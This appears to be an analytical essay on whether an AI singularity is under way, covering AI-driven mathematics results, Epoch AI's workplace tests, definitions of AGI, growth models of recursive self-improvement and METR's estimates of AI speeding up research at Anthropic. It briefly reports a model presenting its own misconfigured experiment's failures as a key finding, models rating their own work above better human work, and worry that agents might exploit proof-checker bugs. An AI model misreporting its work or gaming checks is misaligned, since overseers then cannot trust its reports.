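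Whether a singularity has arrived also depends on the definition. Chalmers requires an intelligence explosion but leaves open whether people stay in control, so an explosion that people controlled would count for him but not for Jackson. Data won't settle that disagreement, so it would help if people who announce or deny a singularity said which tests they were using. Nordhaus wanted his tests to provide a "running scoreboard" on growth, and the same approach would suit the other elements because, unlike a yes or no, it can show that AI has passed one test and is nowhere near another.

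### Whether anyone would notice in time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, suggests that people might enter a singularity without noticing. Something similar happened with a smaller milestone, the Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in conversation. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that people had talked about the test for decades, but daily life mostly carried on as before when AI passed the popular version of it.

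Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break. Marcus doubts that our descendants will pick out any single moment as the singularity. Even a sharp break would be slow to show up in official statistics. For example, the committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

If economic growth were 2 per cent this year and doubled every year, it would rise to 4, 8, 16 and then 32 per cent. The 4 per cent year would look like a good year, but the American economy has grown faster than that without AI. Economists might agree that something extraordinary was happening once they had the figures for the 8 per cent year, but the 16 per cent year would already have started by then.

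Some of these tests could give a warning much earlier than others. If AI began to improve itself, people inside a laboratory would probably notice first, because they would have little work left to do. Forecasters' predictions would start to be badly wrong some time later, and growth figures would change last. A few companies would therefore hold the earliest evidence, and they have commercial reasons to keep it private and, in some cases, to exaggerate it. Outside evaluators could see it for themselves only if they were already working in the laboratories when the change began.

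## Whether AI has surpassed human intelligence

People who say that AI has surpassed human intelligence may mean that it beats most people at many tasks, that it beats the best experts in some fields, or that it beats the best experts in virtually all fields. The evidence now supports the first two claims but not the third, which is roughly what superintelligence means.

AI already outperforms most people at some intellectual tasks. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, where most people could not win any medal. But pocket calculators also outperform most people at arithmetic, so beating most people at a task does not by itself show that a singularity has begun.

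### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers the best test of the second claim, because experts have already tried and failed to solve its famous open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four, so the annual pace was about sixteen times higher.

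Some of the recent solutions came from people working with heavy AI assistance, not from AI alone. Papers also mention problems because they are useful or easy to state, so the top 100 are not necessarily the hardest. Neither point could explain such a large jump.

An early success came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n* pairs, since nearly every point has a neighbour above it and another to its right. A cleverly scaled grid does slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. Specifically, he proposed that for any fixed δ above zero, however small, the count stays below *n* to the power 1 + δ once *n* is large enough. The model proved that for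 some fixed δ above zero, arbitrarily large sets of points can exceed this limit. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder.

At that stage, people could reasonably suspect that AI was solving problems that nobody had worked on very hard. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes a website where a mathematician named Bloom collected Erdős's problems. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but in some cases somebody had only rediscovered a years-old solution.

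According to djbinder, counterexamples make up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against another suspicion, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can search for. AI did find one in July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea in algebra, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts.

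On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these results as full solutions, and that 42 per cent come with a complete proof that a computer can check. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI says that almost all of the results came from a single agent given a single prompt (*OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, Slashdot, 2026).

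The model failed on about nine in ten of the 372 problems, and OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the proofs. Still, no mathematician could have solved even a tenth of the problems with three hours for each.

The solutions also took more than brute force. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says his favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer repeats the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they skilfully apply again and again. On that view, the model did what good mathematicians do, but could draw on everybody's tricks.

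### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overshoots by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion.

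In August 2026, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

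On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in a different way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his own account, which is the best evidence of what each of them did.

The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that settles a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so there can be at most *d* solutions. If each solution is a zero repeated *m* times, as 3 is a double zero of (*x* − 3)², the limit falls to *d*/*m*. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so this technique is hard to extend to the primes.

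Alpöge says he had the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a toy version of the problem, and guided the work to the right full-scale equivalent. Claude then supplied much of what was missing. For example, it suggested imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one kind of symmetry to another. The chain would have about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected that detail alone to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote.

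The human contribution was the strategy, and most of the later ideas seem to have been Claude's. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so there is reason to be a little wary of the credit he gives it, though mathematicians don't usually give away credit for the most famous theorem in their field. Nobody knows whether Claude needed him. It had failed in August, but by November the timeline in his letter included a relevant result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, and Anthropic may have had a better model.

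Credit was even harder to settle in September, when OpenAI announced that its internal model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denied this. If a model starts from an idea that people have just had, its success is weaker evidence of what it could do without them.

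There is no such doubt about whether the Riemann proof is correct. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, put it at more than 250,000 pages. No human referee could read that much, but none had to. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after four kinds of check:

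1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in the library.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

One of those checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he built it after AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people had begun to wonder whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try to do this unless somebody asked it to.

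Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis counters the suspicion that AI only solves problems that happen to suit it. For decades, people had named this problem as the one whose solution would warn of dangerously advanced AI. He is right that choosing the problem beforehand makes the proof much better evidence than a success picked out afterwards. The proof also came as a shock, because the forecast on Metaculus just before the announcement was 2035.

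### Solving problems and choosing them

Mathematicians have to find problems worth solving as well as solve them. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, points out that anyone can generate open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi. Almost none of these are worth solving, because the answers would teach nobody anything. He thinks good problems could become scarce as AI uses them up, and he compares this to a country surrounded by ocean running short of drinking water. OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems in October, so the model did not have to find any of them itself.

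Models are also poor at explaining what they have found. In August, Alpöge announced a result about the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written". When Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, it had no ordinary written paper. He expected other people to simplify the proof massively, perhaps immediately, and by 25 November somebody had posted a version of only 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed that version with his own computer checks.

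Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the October papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central to mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI too.

The second claim is therefore true in a fairly precise sense. AI now beats the best mathematicians at solving many well-stated problems, sometimes with almost no human help. Nobody has shown that it beats them at choosing what to work on or making the answers understandable, but this is little comfort, since mathematicians used to be famous mostly for solving problems.

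### Epoch AI's test on its own work

For the third claim to be true, AI must beat the best experts at almost everything, so it should at least be able to do ordinary professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this with work its own staff do.

In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch marked the results against a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right. The score is the percentage of items met, and 100 per cent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent.

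In November, Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor would on one task, analysing a data centre.

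A model can average 82 per cent and still fail every task if passing requires meeting every rubric item. Suppose a task has ten items and a model has an 82 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent per item, it would do so about once in 75 attempts, and even at 95 per cent it would fail two tasks in five. Real rubric items are not independent, but a model with a high average can still make mistakes in most tasks. Someone who could have done the job still has to find and fix them.

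In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had seen many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart so crowded it was hard to read. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

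The verdict may be a bit harsh. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered makes it more likely that the results will show it has mastered none. The graders may also have been stricter because they were judging whether AI could do their colleagues' jobs. And the leading Claude model went from 65 to 82 per cent in under a month, so the result could be out of date by spring, although the two rounds may not be fully comparable.

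But the bar was also low for the third claim, since it was set at the level of a competent employee, far below the best designer or researcher in the world. One small organisation can't represent every field, so wider tests matter too. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a deliberately very hard test across 11 fields, including law, biology, finance and chip design, on which the best model scored 12 per cent in early November. Without a score for human experts on the same tasks, this result shows that the models have a lot left to learn, but not that people do better. In July, researchers at Berkeley found scores below 25 per cent on job tasks from more than 50 industries, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026), though better models have come out since.

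Epoch's result is better evidence against the third claim than either of these, because there the human standard is known.

### Why ability is so uneven

Researchers call this pattern "jagged" ability, and it appears even between technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but only 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Rankings can also change with the test. Fable 5.2 easily beat GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's test of office work, but GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the GDPx test a few weeks later, despite being weak at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

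This is largely because some answers are far easier to check than others. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. According to the conjecture, such a map can always be reversed if a certain determinant is constant and not zero. To check a counterexample, you compute the determinant and find two different points that the map sends to the same place. This takes minutes, although finding the map took mathematicians decades.

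Epoch AI has collected unsolved problems, each with a program that can check whether a solution is correct. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

Easy checking helps in two ways. The more obvious is that a model can try many times. If it solves a problem on 1 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, and the checker finds the right answer. Without a checker, you have 300 answers, about three of them right, and you can't tell which. You could ask the model to choose, but models that rate their own work above better human work are not good judges.

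The second way is through reinforcement learning, since a program can score millions of attempts without anyone reading them. For a clear chart or a promising research question, a person has to judge each attempt, and people often disagree. Reinforcement learning probably matters more than repeated attempts for the October results, because each result took only about three hours of computing, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

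Games fit the same pattern, since a program can always check who won. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would include a good deal of AI research.

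GPT-6.2 Astra is weak at software engineering even though programs are easy to test, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain what AI does well. One reason for the weakness could be that a test shows only whether a program works, not whether other engineers will be able to maintain it. Another could be that companies choose what to train for. Some jobs also depend on unwritten standards. A new designer at Epoch would learn the house style from a few weeks of corrections, but a model with fixed weights would not.

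AI's uneven abilities surprise us because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a great theorem can probably also recognize a failed experiment. With AI, an impressive proof doesn't show that the model can be trusted with a chart, nor does a bad chart give us reason to doubt the proof.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Whether AI this uneven counts as AGI depends on the definition. A broad one, such as matching people across the range of mental tasks, does not specify which people or how much of the range.

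*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, based on a theory that psychologists use for human intelligence tests, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. The ten include mathematics, reading and writing, reasoning, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. A system that matched the adult on all ten would score 100 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent.

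Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a Nature comment in February 2026 that human-level AI already exists. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require perfection or skill at every task, since no person has either. They judge whether a system's abilities are broad and deep enough by the kinds of evidence people accept from each other, such as conversation, exams and solved problems.

GPT-5, which was available when both groups wrote, shows how the two definitions differ. Under the first, it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not permanently learn anything from a conversation. With middling scores elsewhere, it got 57 per cent overall, so it wasn't AGI. Under the second, its ability to discuss almost any subject, pass professional exams and write working programs counts as evidence of general intelligence.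 Its poor memory would not rule it out, because people don't need a good memory to count as generally intelligent. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had a normal IQ. Nobody concluded that he lacked general intelligence, though he too would have scored below 100 per cent under the first definition.

A third definition, from OpenAI's charter, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues cites a test of 240 real freelance projects, on which GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent.

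| Definition | What it requires | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth of ability that would count as general intelligence in a person | Passes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's level on all ten abilities | Fails, with 57 per cent |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Fails; it managed 1.7 per cent of freelance projects |

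The score of 57 per cent also depends on using an ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The same reader reports that a formula penalising uneven profiles reduces it to about 24 per cent. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would reduce it to zero because one of the scores is zero. The right formula depends on whether other abilities can stand in for a missing one, and for many jobs they can't.

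None of these definitions measures whether AI has *surpassed* people. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so an otherwise identical model that could also prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same overall score, 57 per cent. A system could also score 100 per cent without ever outdoing an expert at anything.

Evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same new model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The same model failed all of Epoch's tasks in November. Mollick asked it to do things like start a profitable business and conduct original academic research, and he was impressed by what it could do at its best. Epoch tested whether it could do an ordinary day's work unsupervised.

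## Whether AI is improving itself

"Self-improvement" nearly always means a model building its successor, since a model's weights stay fixed while it runs. A model might be very good at this even if it fails at an ordinary day's office work.

People use "self-improvement" for three different arrangements. In the first, a researcher has an idea, asks a model to write the code for an experiment, and reads the result. In the second, AI does most of the research, but people still choose the problems and decide which results to believe. In the third, a closed loop, AI makes those decisions too, and each model produces the next with nobody involved. Only the closed loop is recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it has one, and Kaplan wrote in December that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The evidence from 2026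 shows how far the laboratories have moved towards the second arrangement.

### The growth model

Economists describe the loop with a short equation. If *C* is the capability of AI and *E* is the research effort that goes into improving it, then

growth rate of *C* = *k* × *E*ᵃ / *C*ᵇ

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. It is normally below one, because researchers who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", a term that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also uses. The exponent *b* measures how much harder the next improvement gets as the easy ideas run out.

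While people supply the effort, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI supplies it, *E* rises in proportion to *C*, and the growth rate becomes *k* times *C* to the power *a* − *b*. The growth rate then increases with *C* only if *a* exceeds *b*. This condition is close to a measurable form of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The equation is also Nordhaus's model of knowledge, with his β equal to 1 + *a* − *b*.

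If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power 0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.5, the growth rate falls slightly with each doubling, so the next one takes about 7 per cent more time.

| | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.4 | *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
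| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 22.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |

In theory, the accelerating case fits infinitely many doublings into 7.7 years. Real software would reach some limit first, and Davidson and Houlden include the distance to that limit as one of the main unknowns in their model of the loop.

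Even in the slowing case, ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as capable in 14 years, which would change the world a great deal without any explosion. The two cases also look much alike at the start, because their second doublings differ by about ten weeks, and nobody could reliably detect that difference in a year or two of noisy benchmark scores.

### How fast the ideas run out

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, argued that fully automating AI research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", driven by better algorithms without new chips. They thought the evidence on past research was compatible with the gains from software improvements outpacing the growing difficulty of finding more.

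The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported. One of his reasons is that good ideas tend to get harder to find, so a constant rate of progress takes more and more effort.

Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over roughly the same four decades, density doubled about 21 times, making it about two million times greater. For growth to have stayed steady, 18 to the power *a* must equal two million to the power *b*, so *a* is about five times *b*. The rise in researchers is therefore weaker support for Thorstad than it seems, because if denser chips had supplied their own researchers in proportion,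 chip-making would have exploded.

They didn't, so the example doesn't prove Eth and Davidson right either. But it does show that an explosion can't be ruled out just because ideas are getting harder to find. Sceptics need to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI increases research effort. Nobody has measured the two exponents well for AI, and data from when people did the research may be a poor guide to what happens when machines do it.

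The hypothesis Thorstad attacks is also much more specific than *a* exceeding *b*: self-improving systems will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In the accelerating example above, a thousandfold gain still takes nearly six years. And if *C* stands for how efficiently software uses its chips, a thousandfold gain in *C* need not bring a comparable gain in intelligence. Thorstad could therefore be right about the singularity hypothesis even if AI progress does speed itself up.

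### Human steps and scarce chips

The equation applies only if AI can supply all the effort. By Amdahl's law, if people still do a tenth of the work, research can't speed up more than tenfold. If AI does the other nine tenths *s* times as fast as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*), which is 5.3 when *s* is 10 and 9.2 when *s* is 100.

The share of tasks that only people can do may not stay at a tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes two ways better technology helps research. It gets more AI work out of each unit of computing, and it shrinks the share of tasks that need people. If that share halves whenever capability doubles, the ceiling rises from 10 to 20 to 40, and people slow the process down without setting a fixed limit on its speed. But if AI can't learn the last few per cent of tasks from more of the same training,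 the ceiling stays where it is.

Computing power is a harder constraint to overcome, because an AI researcher has to test ideas as well as think of them. Economists describe this constraint using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. If it is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments.

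In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour from laboratories' past spending. In the baseline version of their model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. A second version accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts the elasticity at about zero, which means a shortage could stop one. Whitfill and Wu say they had limited data on research computing and wages.

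So the dispute depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments on small models. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for training and experiments in the past, which would let researchers run more tests on the same chips. That helps much less if an idea that works on a small model often fails on a large one, because researchers then have to use the computing power they save on larger tests.

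*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes further constraints. A laboratory could run short of data, of computing to train the final model, or of computing to run its AI researchers. Because all of these compete for the same chips, a company that gives more chips to its AI researchers has fewer left for their experiments.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic's June post gives the fullest figures from inside a laboratory. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code rather than their value.

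METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how eight times as much code might affect research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has sped up nothing else, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, under a standard economic formula. The result barely changes if you vary how easily code can replace other work. But progress also depends on computing. On one estimate that Kwa uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, so 2.8 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the progress.

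The number of lines is a weak measure of productivity, because AI may take more lines to do the same job and people ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task. Allowing for all this, Kwa settled on about 2.5 as a reasonable estimate of the gain per researcher.

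Evidence from other companies suggests discounting gains in code output even further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They doubled the number of code changes they submitted, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

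If Anthropic turned code into results at that rate, eight times the code would yield only about 1.7 times the output. That estimate is probably too low for a laboratory, because researchers can use a new program the same day, without the testing, legal review and wait for customers that a commercial release involves.

Staff estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are bad at judging this. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. METR (2026) also warns that the technical workers it surveyed had trouble accurately answering complicated questions about quantities.

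Some of Anthropic's tests do not rely on self-reports. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in a week. However, the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

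Both tests gave the AI a score to aim at, and AI does best on tasks of that kind. Anthropic's evidence on judgement is much weaker. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how things had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. That is a real improvement, but the test covered only moments when researchers had gone wrong, as the company acknowledges, and the judge was also Claude. Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more fairly by having experts grade two papers by AI agents, and both got clear rejections.

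By last summer, AI was doing most of the coding and much of the experimental work at Anthropic, while people still decided what was worth doing. Anthropic argues that this division of work may be enough for gains to compound even if AI never develops good research taste, because most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

### METR's estimate

The best outside evidence is METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal scores, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other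 companies' models. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, so the 80 per cent applies only to the recent pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check this finding. This is the most important part, because the theoretical dispute is about diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

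A doubling of overall progress would mean that researchers themselves had sped up by far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes through the arithmetic:

1. Capability comes from better software and from more computing for training. AI speeds up only the software, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
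3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about ten.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, stresses that the figure of ten is very uncertain. It is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic staff give informally, but four times Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring. A rise that large in roughly half a year would be extraordinary. Anthropic's internal models may have improved that much, or AI may account for less of the doubling than METR thinks.

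Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the second explanation. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments, and that computing deserves part of the credit. Under the formula Kwa used, software improves about 2.1 times as fast if labour alone becomes four times as productive, and four times as fast if experimental computing also rises fourfold. By this calculation, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half.

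METR is confident that faster growth in *training* computing doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use of chips, so Tadepalli's objection still stands. Even if AI caused the extra spending by making it worthwhile, a loop that needs a matching supply of new chips in every cycle can go only as fast as factories can make them and investors will fund them.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of progress plausibly attributable to AI. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

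### OpenAI's pretraining record

The loss figures that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models on 22 November look even more dramatic. According to Cotra and Denain, loss began falling about seven times as fast in February 2026.

The timing fits the idea that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but the bend may instead reflect OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed an old problem, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power it had already built up. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but doesn't claim that it is definitely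 true.

Catching up on a backlog seems a good null hypothesis for why loss is falling at a new rate. A company can catch up only once, so if loss keeps falling at that rate through 2027, the backlog will no longer explain it.

A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that AI is getting better seven times as fast. Two broad indices of capability don't show the same bend, and METR published a note on the mismatch on 5 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article for a Swedish news site, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

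People have caused a speed-up in AI progress before. Epoch AI dates the earlier acceleration in AI capability to 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. Companies were then using more reinforcement learning and more computing per question, both of which were human ideas. One of Epoch's four measures shows no acceleration, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

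Anthropic's evidence is better than OpenAI's, even though its number is smaller, because METR looked inside Anthropic for the cause. OpenAI published a curve that has several possible causes. Together, they make it likely that AI is now speeding up AI research, by somewhere between a modest amount and a doubling. They don't show that each gain is making the next one come sooner, which the growth model requires for an explosion.

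### Forecasts

Forecasters nevertheless reacted strongly to METR's report. The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the group's November update (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI. The group's forecasters all now expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

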